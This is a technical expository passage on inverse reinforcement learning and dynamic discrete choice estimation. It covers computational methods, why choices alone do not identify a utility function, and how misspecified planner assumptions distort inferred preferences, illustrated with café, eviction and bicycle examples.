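At the corner, one feature counts donuts, the other counts café meals, and both weights start at 0. With these weights, the planner stops for donuts 50% of the time, but the person did so on one day in eleven, or 9%. The first update, with a step size of 1, lowers the donut weight by 0.41 and raises the café weight by 0.41, which reduces the predicted share of donut stops to 31%. After more updates, the predicted share comes to match the observed 9%.

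Rawat and Rust show that the observed feature total minus the predicted total is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, so raising the likelihood and matching the features are the same calculation. Hidden shocks and an entropy bonus lead to the same choice model, as Kang (2026) also proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. An economist can therefore use the machine-learning algorithm to fit a DDC model, and a machine-learning researcher can use the Hotz–Miller shortcut.

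### Why the planner takes most of the time

Each evaluation of the likelihood may require solving the whole planning problem. If any state can follow any other, one pass of the Bellman equation through 5,400 states and four actions takes more than 100 million multiplications. A model of daily decisions needs a discount factor γ very close to 1. At γ = 0.9997, value iteration, which repeats this pass, takes about 7,700 passes to guarantee a tenfold reduction in the error. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, needs far fewer rounds, but each round solves a system with as many equations as states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation, so six variables with ten values each make a million states.

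Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, argue that the Hotz–Miller shortcut avoids this only when utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that economists are wrong to think it always does. If utility is a neural network, every change to the network requires solving the linear equations again. The likelihood then also has many local peaks, so the modeller has to repeat the search from many random starting points.

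Their own estimator, called unnested fixed point, avoids the problem by counting visits. In the formula for V(corner) above, the numbers 10/11 and 1/11 came from the observed choices alone. In general, the value of following the observed policy is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected discounted number of visits to each pair times its utility. These visit counts stay the same when the modeller tries a new utility function.

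Computing visit counts from every possible starting state would still take too long. But the utilities must make the differences in Q match the observed log odds in each state. Oğuz and Bray combine these conditions into random weighted sums, slightly more of them than there are unknowns, and need only one set of visit counts for each sum. They then look for the utilities that bring all the sums as close to zero as possible.

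The test used simulated data about a grocery store manager who decides each day how much stock to order. The aim was to use a small neural network to recover the cost of holding stock, an irregular function of three variables. The table gives the average computing time on one processor core for the 5,400-state version, using one of the optimisers tested.

| Method | Solved once | Each starting point | 21 starting points |
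|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | – | 433,586 seconds | 105 days |
| Hotz–Miller | – | 443,627 seconds | 108 days |
| Hotz–Miller, faster version | – | 273,470 seconds | 66 days |
| Unnested fixed point | 872 seconds | 20 seconds | 22 minutes |

The faster version of Hotz–Miller ignores the average level of V, which doesn't affect choices. The times for the first three methods are underestimates, because Oğuz and Bray stopped every run after seven days. On the larger model, this limit cut off about 60% of the runs of the first two methods.

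Using 21 starting points is reasonable because about four fifths of the nested fixed point runs on the smaller model ended with an error at least 50% larger than the best run's. At that rate, 21 attempts are enough for a 99% chance that at least one does better. Even from a single starting point, the new estimator was 435 to 7,575 times faster than the nested fixed point method, depending on the network and the optimiser. Its best estimates explained about 97% of the variation in the true cost, compared with 98% for the nested fixed point method on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one.

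These figures are for problems where the Hotz–Miller shortcut fails. When the utility is a weighted sum of features, the shortcut already solves its equations only once, so the gain would be much smaller.

Oğuz and Bray also fitted a model to real orders of laundry detergent by 67 stores in Shanghai. Solving for the visit counts took 208 minutes, and each of 1,000 searches then took 1.4 minutes. Of these searches, 383 ended within 0.5% of the best score, but their cost functions differed somewhat. A modeller who had run only one search could not have known how much they differed.

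### Adversarial methods

When there are too many states to list, the modeller has to approximate, for example by improving the planner a little after each change to the utilities instead of solving its problem completely. Rawat and Rust describe a 2016 method, guided cost learning, that does this with neural networks. It corrects for the unfinished planner by giving more weight to simulated paths that a fully trained planner would take more often.

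Adversarial methods replace the likelihood with a contest between a simulated planner and a classifier, like the one Kim and colleagues used for the road-crossing game. The planner learns by trial and error in a simulator, so nobody has to write down the transition probabilities. This works well for imitation, but the classifier compares how often the person and the planner reach each state, which depends on the environment as well as on what the person wants. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust cite, a simulated four-legged robot trained this way failed completely when two of its legs stopped working. A later adversarial method, which tries to separate the utilities from the effects of the environment, let the robot learn a new way to crawl.

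### Learning values from recorded transitions

Other methods, which machine-learning researchers call model-free, use neither a simulator nor the transition probabilities. They use records of the form (s, a, s′), where s is the state the person was in, a is the action they took and s′ is the state they ended up in.

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019; final version 2025), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, start from the Hotz–Miller shortcut. This shortcut requires, for each feature, the discounted total that the person will accumulate after taking action a in state s. The total equals the feature's value now plus γ times the expected total from the next state and action. They approximate the totals by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as powers of the mileage in Rust's bus problem. They choose the weights that make the two sides of the equation for the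 total agree on average over the recorded transitions, which requires solving a single small system of linear equations.

The method also handles continuous states without dividing them into a grid. Adusumilli and Eckardt find it much faster than earlier methods, except in problems whose special structure lets those methods compute only a few steps ahead, where the speeds are comparable. The method uses the data less efficiently than the nested fixed point method if the modeller knows the correct formula for the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) combines the same kind of learning with simulated future paths, which again requires a model of the transitions.

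Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network creates a new problem when an action can lead to different states. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. With γ = 1 and no immediate utility, its Q is 5. But each recorded transition includes only one of the two states, so even the correct values give a squared error of 25 on every transition. A network trained to reduce this error can do so by assigning the two states values that are too close together.

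Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, solve this with a second network that learns the average value of the next state. Their method, GLADIUS, subtracts the spread around this average from the error, because that part of the error comes from chance. The first network learns Q by making the observed choices probable while keeping the remaining error small. The utility is Q minus γ times the second network's output, provided the modeller knows the utility of one action in every state.

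Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS finds the correct values given enough data and training, if its networks can represent them. They tested it on simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large number of states, where it matched or outperformed the existing methods. They call a method scalable if it can handle 20¹⁰ states, about ten trillion.

### The hidden assumption of correct beliefs

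People choose according to what they expect to happen, but a model-free method replaces those expectations with records of what did happen. Rawat and Rust point out that this assumes people have "rational expectations", meaning that their beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities.

Suppose someone at the corner believes the café is always open, when in fact it is closed half the time and a closed café yields 0. Donuts are worth 5.5 to them and a meal at the café 7.8, so with α = 1 and γ = 1 they walk on ten times out of eleven. In the data a model-free method uses, walking on leads to a meal only half the time. If the modeller knows the utility of the donuts, the observed odds imply that walking on is worth 7.8, so the method estimates the utility of a meal at the café as 15.6. This is twice the true value because the method can only account for the person's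 choices by raising the café's utility.

A method that uses explicit transition probabilities makes the same mistake if the modeller fills in the true ones. But the modeller can use the person's beliefs instead, as Reddy and colleagues did for the Lunar Lander players. Jarrett and colleagues generalise this by dividing the planner's parameters into those the modeller fixes and those they infer. Beliefs about how the world works can go in either group. A model-free method has no transition probabilities to replace.

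It also can't by itself predict what the person will do when the environment changes. If roadworks close the main street, the old records don't show where people end up when they try to use it. Rawat and Rust conclude that such predictions still require a model of the transitions, even if the modeller inferred the utilities without one.

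## Which utility functions fit the same choices when the planner is right?

Suppose the modeller has assumed the right planner, knows α, γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched the person long enough to know π(a|s) in every state without statistical error. For the planners in common use, even unlimited data of this kind don't single out one utility function. Economists call this a failure of *identification*.

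### One free number for each state

The log odds of softmax choices depend only on differences between Q values in the same state. They carry no information about whether the Q values in one state are higher than those in another. The modeller can therefore lower every Q value in state s by the same amount, h(s), and the choices stay the same. This utility function does it:

U′(s,a) = U(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

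The change from U to U′ is called *potential shaping*, and h can be any function of the state. The person gives up h(s) when they act in s and gains h(s′), discounted by one step, for the state they reach. To check that this leaves choices alone, guess that the value of each state under U′ is V(s) − h(s). Writing E for the average over next states,

Q′(s,a) = U(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

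The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s). The maximum of these values, their average over the person's own choices, and the soft value all fall by h(s) too, so the guess was right for all three softmax planners.

A counting argument by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how much is missing. With n states and k actions, the utility function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. For the soft-Q planner, they prove that every utility function that fits has the form

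U(s,a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v is any function of the state, and turns out to be the soft value. If the modeller knew how good it was for the person to be in each state, the choices would determine the rest.

### A utility function that always fits

Setting v to zero everywhere gives U′(s,a) = (1/α) log π(a|s), which is log π(a|s) when α = 1. This function fits any softmax policy exactly. The soft value of every state is then zero, so the future never affects a decision, and the fit is exact for every γ and every set of transition probabilities.

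The person on the café map who passes the corner walks on ten times out of eleven. With α = 1, this function assigns −0.10 to walking on, −2.40 to donuts and 0 to eating at the café, since eating is the only action there and log 1 = 0. By this account, the person walks to a meal that is worth nothing to them. Because the function only restates the policy as utilities, it would still predict that they walk on ten times out of eleven if the café's food became worthless. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a utility function describes what someone wants.

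### The evicted tenant

The functions that fit can also differ on what is good for the person. Suppose that each month, someone living in a flat can stay or move out, and someone outside can move in or stay out. Let γ = 0.9. Under U, each month in the flat is worth 1. Under U′, moving in is worth 9 and living there is worth nothing. Potential shaping turns U into U′, with h = 10 in the flat and 0 outside.

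| | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the flat | 1 | 0 |
| Move out | 1 | −9 |
| Move in | 0 | 9 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Value of being in the flat | 10 | 0 |
| The same, with an eviction every month | 5.26 | 42.6 |

For an optimal-Q planner, staying is worth 0.9 more than moving out under both functions, and moving in is worth 0.9 more than staying out. At α = 1, the person makes the better choice 71% of the time in either case.

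Now the landlord starts evicting the tenant at the end of every month, and the tenant moves back in a month later. Under U, the value of being in the flat is 1 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.9⁴ × 1 + …, or 5.26. Under U′, each return brings another 9, and the value is 42.6. Although both models fitted the earlier behaviour perfectly, a modeller using U concludes that the evictions seriously harm the tenant, while one using U′ concludes that they greatly benefit the tenant.

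U′ assigns 0 to staying because staying used to lead to another month in the flat. If the modeller instead made the utility depend on the next state, and subtracted 9 for every move from the flat to the outside, forced or chosen, the value would fall from 0 to −4.74, the same drop as under U. In general, adding γh(s′) − h(s) to U(s,a,s′), which is called potential shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. But nobody had evicted the tenant before, so the modeller can't infer from the earlier choices what utility to give an eviction.

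### What each planner reveals

Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity exactly. They let utility depend on the next state and combine potential shaping with what they call S′-redistribution, which is any change to U(s,a,s′) that leaves its average over next states the same. Redistribution can raise the utility of one outcome of an action and lower the utility of another to compensate. It can also assign any utility to an outcome that never happens.

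For the optimal-Q planner, two utility functions U₁ and U₂ produce the same policy if and only if some h satisfies

E[U₂(s,a,s′)] = E[U₁(s,a,s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)]

for every state and action. The result for the maximum causal entropy planner, which is the soft-Q planner, is the same. Softmax choices thus determine the utility function up to potential shaping and redistribution. This is enough to rank every possible policy in the original MDP from best to worst.

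A perfect maximiser reveals much less, because they never make the mistakes that would show how much worse the other actions are. If the modeller sees every action that is tied for best in each state, U₂ fits whenever there is a function ψ such that

E[U₂(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly the actions that are best under U₁. Here ψ(s) is the value of each state under U₂. The modeller can choose these values freely and then make every inferior action slightly worse than the best one or disastrously worse. Except in an MDP with one state and two actions, the best actions don't generally determine how the other policies rank. If the person habitually breaks ties one way, the modeller may not even learn which policies are best. Someone who always takes the main street to the café might be indifferent between the two streets or might dislike the side street.

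### Why no guarantee survives a change

Skalse and Abate warn that an inferred utility function may fail in a new environment. Their warning applies to all these planners and to any change in the transition probabilities, however small. They measure the disagreement between two utility functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the maximum. Whatever the person's true utility function is, some pairs of functions that fit the person's choices have a disagreement of 1 in the new environment.

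They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where someone who steps right is equally likely to land on the square to the right, the square above that one or the square below it. Suppose one utility function gives 1 for each of these three squares, and a second gives 2 for each diagonal square and −1 for the one straight ahead. Both functions give the opposite values for the squares to the left and 0 for those directly above and below the starting square. A step right averages 1 under either function, so they fit the same choices. Once the ground dries and every step goes straight, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

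This theorem relies on utility that depends on the next state. If the modeller only allows U(s,a), there is nothing to redistribute and the proof no longer applies. But this restriction doesn't restore the guarantee, because U and U′ in the eviction example both depend only on the state and action and still lead to opposite verdicts.

A change in the discount factor causes the same problem, as long as actions affect where the person goes. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person can travel directly to a destination or stop on the way. The modeller adds γX to the utility of going to the stop and subtracts X from the utility of leaving it. With γ = 0.9 and X = 1,000, the bonus is 900 and the later penalty is worth −900 at the start, so they cancel out. For someone with γ = 0.89, the penalty is worth only −890 at the start, so the stop looks 10 better than it should. Changing the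 size and sign of X can produce an error of any size in either direction.

These worst-case results show that the choices alone don't guarantee a correct inference. They don't show that a typical method will infer something absurd. In Skalse and Abate's framework, the inference can be right with high probability if true utility functions tend to be simple and the method prefers simple ones. But this depends on the assumption about simplicity, and the other remedies also require the modeller to add something from outside the choices.

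### Fixing the utility of one action

The usual remedy in econometrics is a reference action whose utility the modeller already knows in every state. For the soft-Q planner, calling this action a₀,

V(s) = U(s,a₀) − (1/α) log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

V is the only unknown here, and there is one equation for each state. Solving these equations gives V, and the choice probabilities then give the utilities of all the other actions.

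Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, list what a modeller must fix in advance: the distribution of the hidden shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future utility from the reference action. Exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data. Under different assumptions, another set fits equally well.

Economists often set the utility of the reference action to zero in every state. In the flat example, this means assigning 0 to both moving out and staying out. The utilities that then fit are 0.9 for staying in the flat and 0.9 for moving in. The tenant collects 0.9 every month and the value of being in the flat is 9, with or without monthly evictions, so the evictions appear to make no difference.

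The convention of setting the utility of moving out to zero introduced a false assumption about the tenant. Under the true utility function U, someone who moves out at the end of a month has still enjoyed that month, which is worth 1. Chou (2016) warns that normalising one action in this way can severely bias predictions about the effects of a policy. A reference action works well when there is independent evidence of its utility, such as a known cost in money.

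### Restricting utility to the state

The modeller can also assume that utility depends only on where the person is, not on what they do there. In the flat example, this leaves only U and versions of U with a constant added to every utility. It rules out U′ because U′ assigns different utilities to staying and moving out.

Cao and colleagues show that when transitions are deterministic, the restriction identifies the utility function, up to a constant, if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the person can go to either one from the same state.

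The condition fails for someone who is at home every evening and at work every day, whatever they choose to do in each place. With γ = 0.9, the modeller can add 9 to every home state and subtract 10 from every work state. From any evening onwards, the bonus at home and the discounted penalty at work cancel, so the choices don't change.

Even where the condition holds, the assumption may be wrong. Moving house is unpleasant in a way that living in either house is not.

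### Watching the same preferences in two environments

A function h that can't be detected from choices in one environment may be detectable from choices in another. Cao and colleagues model two people as having the same utility function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They call such a pair of MDPs *value-distinguishing* if adding a constant is the only change to U(s,a) that is a potential shaping in both. In that case, at most one utility function fits both people, up to a constant. If none fits, the two people don't share a utility function or the model is wrong in some other way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar condition by working out when shaping in two environments could produce identical utility functions.

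Suppose a second person has the same preferences about the flat but a discount factor of 0.5. With α = 1, the probability that they will move in when they are outside is 62% under U and 99% under U′. If U is correct, it takes about three such choices, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

If the second person's discount factor is 0.89, the predictions are 71% and 73%, and reaching the same odds takes about 3,000 choices. Cao and colleagues point out that this limits their theorem in practice, because when the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the utilities.

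They tested the idea on a randomly generated MDP with ten states and five actions. Given one policy with γ = 0.95, their program found utility functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a policy with γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the true function up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. The test was favourable because the program received the exact policies and the discount factors were very far apart.

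A deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose the tenant will leave the city at the end of the year, and where they live in December affects nothing afterwards. Under U, they are indifferent in December between staying and moving out, because they have the month in the flat either way. Under U′, they almost always stay, because moving out lowers their utility by 9. Cao and colleagues prove that choices over a fixed period can identify the utility function up to a constant if the function stays the same throughout, the modeller knows the utility of each final state, and the person's possible paths are varied enough. The modeller has to observe how the choices change as the end approaches, which usually means watching many such periods.

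### When the discount factor is unknown

So far we have assumed that the modeller knows γ. The modeller can't infer it from choices alone, because the utility function log π fits any policy π at any discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar attribute a version of this point to Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that a model with γ = 0 can account for any choices that a forward-looking model can.

Observing people who share a utility function but differ in patience might help narrow down that function. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to infer both the shared function and each person's discount factor. They find that, for maximum causal entropy planners, if the discount factors are wrong, either no utility function fits everybody, so the modeller can detect the mistake, or exactly one fits, up to a constant, and it may be false.

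The flat example shows how the second case can arise. Two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but the modeller believes the second person's is 0.7. A utility function still fits both people's choices perfectly. It assigns −0.9 to moving in, 1.1 to staying in the flat, 2 to moving out and 0 to staying out. The modeller would conclude that both people dislike moving in and enjoy moving out, when they care about neither.

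In experiments with more than two people, Yao and colleagues found that a utility function could fit the choices only for a small set of discount factors. They conclude that in many applications the data can identify both the discount factors and the utility function. Their conclusion assumes that everyone wants the same things, which is more plausible for doctors treating similar patients than for people choosing where to live.

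Economists more often look for something that changes a person's future without changing their present. Suppose the café has live music on Fridays. At the café door, the person can go in or go home, and going home has a known utility of 0. With α = 1, we can infer from their choices at the door that going in has a utility of 8 on most days and 10 on Fridays. The music doesn't affect the utility of the donuts at the corner, one step earlier, but the log odds of walking on are 1.8 higher on Fridays. A difference of 2 in the next step's utility therefore raises the present log odds by 1.8, so γ = 1.8/2 = 0.9.

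The assumption that the music does not affect present utility is an *exclusion restriction*. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that each such restriction gives one equation in which γ is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, though only finitely many. Suppose walking on leads to a street party, which adds 10 to utility in the next step, and then to clearing up, which subtracts 10 in the step after. If this raises the log odds of walking on by 0.9, then 10γ − 10γ² = 0.9, and γ could be 0.9 or 0.1. The effect is small either because the person is patient enough for the clearing up to nearly cancel out the party, or because they are so impatient that even the party matters little.

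A model of a present-biased person has two discount parameters, β and γ, so the modeller needs at least two restrictions to identify them, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains.

### Predictions that every fitting utility function shares

Potential shaping changes the total utility of a course of action by subtracting h at the start and adding a discounted h at the end, because everything in between cancels. If two courses of action start in the same state and reach the same final state at the same time, the difference in their total utility is therefore the same under every utility function that fits. For example, moving into the flat and out again is worth 0.9 more than staying out for two months, under both U and U′. Magnac and Thesmar show that data can identify such a comparison without a reference action, as long as the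 modeller knows γ and the distribution of the shocks.

In 2021, the economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues asked more generally which predictions about a changed environment hold for every fitting utility function. Predictions of behaviour do if the change simply raises or lowers utility by a known amount. For example, if the landlord introduces a rent worth 0.5 a month, U and U′ still differ by the same h, so they predict the same behaviour. At α = 1, both predict that the share of people outside who move in will fall from 71% to 61%, and that a tenant who stays will lose 5 in utility.

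Removing an option is also safe if the other options still lead where they did before. If roadworks close the main street, all the fitting utility functions still predict the same next choice, provided the modeller has seen enough of the side street. But changing where an action leads, as the evictions did, can make their predictions differ.

Even then, a weak assumption may be enough to answer a particular question. Suppose the modeller knows only that, in the month it happens, moving in is no more enjoyable than staying out. This rules out U′ but still allows infinitely many utility functions. Some of them make moving in implausibly unpleasant and moving out implausibly pleasant. A tenant with one of those functions would move out voluntarily each month before the landlord could evict them. Yet under every remaining function, the evictions reduce the value of being in the flat by exactly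 4.74.

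## How wrong are the inferred preferences when the assumed planner is wrong?

A naive hyperbolic planner with k = 1 and α = 1 stands at the corner of the café map. The donuts are worth 5.5 to them. The café's food is worth 10, but it is one step away, so they discount it to 10/2 = 5 and buy a donut 62% of the time. A modeller who assumes an undiscounted softmax planner with the same α treats the log odds of 0.5 as a difference in utility and concludes that the donuts are better by 0.5, when the café's food is actually better by 4.5.

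This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner the modeller assumes and the process that produced the choices. More data only make the modeller more confident in the wrong sign. The 95% interval for the donuts' advantage runs from 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 visits to the corner, and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000.

The fitted model also predicts behaviour very well. It gets the share of donut stops exactly right. If the modeller assumes the self-consistent planner, it predicts that the person will leave home by the main street 57.7% of the time, compared with a true figure of 56.8%. The modeller would need to observe about 18,000 departures, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the wrong model. But an assistant that used the inferred utilities to order the person's meals would bring donuts every day, and each order would give the person 4.5 less utility than a meal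 from the café.

A perfect fit to people's behaviour is no better evidence for the assumed planner than for the inferred utility function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method based on the soft-Q planner returns a well-defined utility function even for people who don't plan that way, but that this function may not be theirs.

### Errors that do no harm

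Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about the planner still let the modeller infer preferences accurately enough. In their setup, the person's real planner g turns a true utility function U* into a policy. The modeller assumes a planner f and, given unlimited data, infers some U for which f(U) = g(U*). The assumed planner is robust to the mistake if every such U is close enough to U*, whatever U* is. "Close enough" can mean that U and U* have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

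When a modeller assumes the optimal-Q softmax planner, the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions in each state with the highest probability. This is because the modeller treats the most likely action as the best one.

At the corner, the hyperbolic planner meets this condition as long as k is below 0.82. With k = 0.5, they value the café's food at 6.67 and walk on 76% of the time. The modeller correctly infers that the café's meal is better, but estimates its advantage as 1.17 instead of 4.5. When k is above 0.82, the planner is more likely to choose the donuts, and the modeller wrongly infers that the donuts are better.

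A soft-Q person can also fail the condition. Suppose that one door leads to ten options worth 1 each and another to a single option worth 3. With α = 1, the ten-option door has a soft value of 3.30, so the person chooses it 58% of the time. A modeller who assumes the optimal-Q planner concludes that the ten-option door is better, even though every option behind it is worth 1 and the other door's option is worth 3.

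Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming an optimal-Q or soft-Q planner guarantees the right ranking only if the assumption is wrong about nothing except α. A wrong α only rescales the utilities, which doesn't change their ranking, and α may even vary with the person's utility function.

Suppose the person at the corner can also go home hungry, which is worth 0. They choose the café 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two options at random. The softmax modeller correctly infers that the café is best, but also infers that donuts are no better than going hungry, because the person chooses each of those two options 5% of the time. If the café closed, the modeller would expect the person to go home hungry half the time.

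*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers someone who pursues a slightly wrong utility function but plans correctly for it. If the same function explains their behaviour in every environment considered, acting on the inferred utilities works about as well in a new environment as the person's own choices would. A hyperbolic discounter doesn't meet this condition, because the utilities that explain the donut stops wrongly predict which meals they order in advance.

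If the modeller assumes that the person always takes the best action, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong preferences. Even if the person does always choose the best action, their choices generally don't determine how they rank the policies. To recover the best policies, the modeller has to treat the actions the person takes as exactly the best ones. Any other planner would take a different set of actions for some utility function, and the inference would then fail.

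### Slightly wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct utilities. Their result covers every planner whose choices are unaffected by potential shaping, including the optimal-Q planner, the soft-Q planner and the perfect maximiser. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect what happens next.

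A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can make a person seem to dislike something they like. Suppose a person can hire a bicycle by giving up 100 in utility now as a deposit and getting back 110 in the next step. The ride itself is worth 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so hiring is worth 0.5 − 100 + 99 = −0.5. With α = 1, the person hires the bicycle 38% of the time. A modeller who knows about the deposit and the refund but assumes γ = 0.91 values the refund at 100.1, and will conclude that the ride is worth −0.6. The error of 1.1 is the refund times the error in γ, so a refund ten times as large would produce an error of 11.

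Wrong transition probabilities have the same effect. If a shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident with a reward of −1,000, a modeller who believes the chance is two in a thousand overestimates the shortcut's appeal by 1.

Skalse and Abate score errors in the inferred preferences from 0 to 1, on the same scale they use for disagreements between utility functions in a new environment. They show that however small the modeller's error in γ or the transition probabilities, the score can be 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large. Even when the planner is specified correctly, different utility functions can fit the same choices. Two of these functions can have a disagreement of 1 under another discount factor, so the function the modeller infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

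This is again a worst case, and few everyday decisions involve a deposit 200 times as valuable as the thing it pays for. But decisions about education, health and savings often have small immediate consequences and large later ones, and a modeller rarely has good evidence about a person's exact γ.

### Slightly wrong choice probabilities

The assumed planner might instead be slightly wrong, with choice probabilities that are always close to the person's. Skalse and Abate find that the inferred preferences are then sure to be close to the person's only if the planner always turns utility functions that are far apart into policies that are far apart. No continuous planner does this when the distance between two utility functions measures how much they disagree about the ranking of policies.

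Suppose one person's utility for donuts is 0.02 higher than for the café, and another's is 0.02 lower. At α = 1, the first buys donuts 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted share can lead us to infer the opposite ranking. Halving the difference in utility halves the error needed, so an arbitrarily small error can be enough if the utilities are sufficiently close.

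Skalse and Abate point out that their proof depends on utility functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely and natural to exclude. The mistake also does little harm in the example, since getting the wrong meal lowers each person's utility by at most 0.02. This theorem is therefore less worrying than the one about discount factors, where the utilities can be arbitrarily large.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures both kinds of error differently. The error in the utilities is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The error in the planner is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the person's policy and the assumed one.

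The worst case is as bad as anything in Skalse and Abate. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, for any assumed planner and any record of choices there is a possible person whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. This person can differ from the assumed planner by as little as one likes, in every state and for every utility function. Yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible error.

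The proof changes the person's planner only at the recorded actions, where it adds narrow spikes of probability. A spike that is a billion times as high as its surroundings but covers only a trillionth of the range of actions contains about 0.1% of the choices, so it hardly affects the overall policy. But if only people with one particular utility function have spikes at the recorded actions, those actions are strong evidence for that function, and a modeller who doesn't know about the spikes infers a different one. Hong and colleagues consider such spikes unlikely in practice, because the person would have to favour one exact angle of the wheel and almost never choose the angles next to it.

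### When the error stays proportionate

The other half of their paper gives a condition that rules out such spikes. As the utility parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. If this holds for both the person's planner and the assumed one, then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers the states the person visits, and uses only their true utility function. The assumed planner's errors in states the person never visits therefore do no harm.

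A bound like this one, proportional to the error in the planner, is useful when that error is small but gives no protection against a large bias. Suppose that on the café map the modeller knows that donuts are worth 5.5 and that the café is worth between 5 and 10, which makes c about 0.011. If the person is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05, the modeller infers 9.52 for the café instead of 10. The squared error is 0.23, and the guarantee limits it to 0.31. If k = 1, the modeller infers 5. The squared error is then 25, the largest possible in this range, while the guarantee allows 396.

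Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ or in the transition probabilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues limit the size of utilities in advance, and that limit appears in their bound, whereas Skalse and Abate allow utilities of any size. The bicycle example is consistent with both results, since the error in the value of the ride was proportional to the error in γ, and the refund determined how large it was for a given error in γ.

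Skalse and Abate raise three other objections to the analysis. Parameters that are close together can still produce opposite rankings, as with the two people separated by 0.04. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one utility function fits the data best, which is usually false. Skalse and Abate also find the curvature condition opaque. Hong and colleagues describe it as requiring that once raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again, and they acknowledge that simple navigation problems can violate it.

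The sophisticated planner on the café map is such a case. With k = 1 and α = 5, the planner takes the main street 92% of the time if donuts are worth 4, 36% if they are worth 5.5, and 84% if 7. So the condition can fail for an ordinary, well-studied bias.

Hong and colleagues found no catastrophic errors in simulations. On three small grids, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some agents underestimated this chance and others discounted future rewards too heavily. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily with the KL divergence. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the modeller had to infer the landing pad's position from the flights of pilots who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

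Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation into a near-perfect planner, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step moved the assumed planner directly towards the model of how people actually played, whereas a real modeller corrects one bias at a time and may have to guess which one. The experiment also inferred only where the players were trying to go, a single number, and not how much they wanted to get there.

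### Biases can make preferences easier to infer

A real person's utility function can't be observed to check an inference, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) simulated people with known utilities. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, optimists overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and myopic planners look only a few steps ahead. The tests used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate utility functions.

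When the modeller knew the bias and its strength and had observed 30 actions, every bias except one had some setting at which inference was better than for a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which each further gain or loss matters less to people and losses may matter more than gains. Chan and colleagues selected the best setting of each bias after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference harder. Biases can help because a modeller learns about utility from a choice only if different utility functions would have led to different choices, and a rational person may do the same thing under many utility functions.

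In one grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a small one is closer. The rational agent makes a detour to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1. An agent who plans five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can tell which value the small reward has for that agent.

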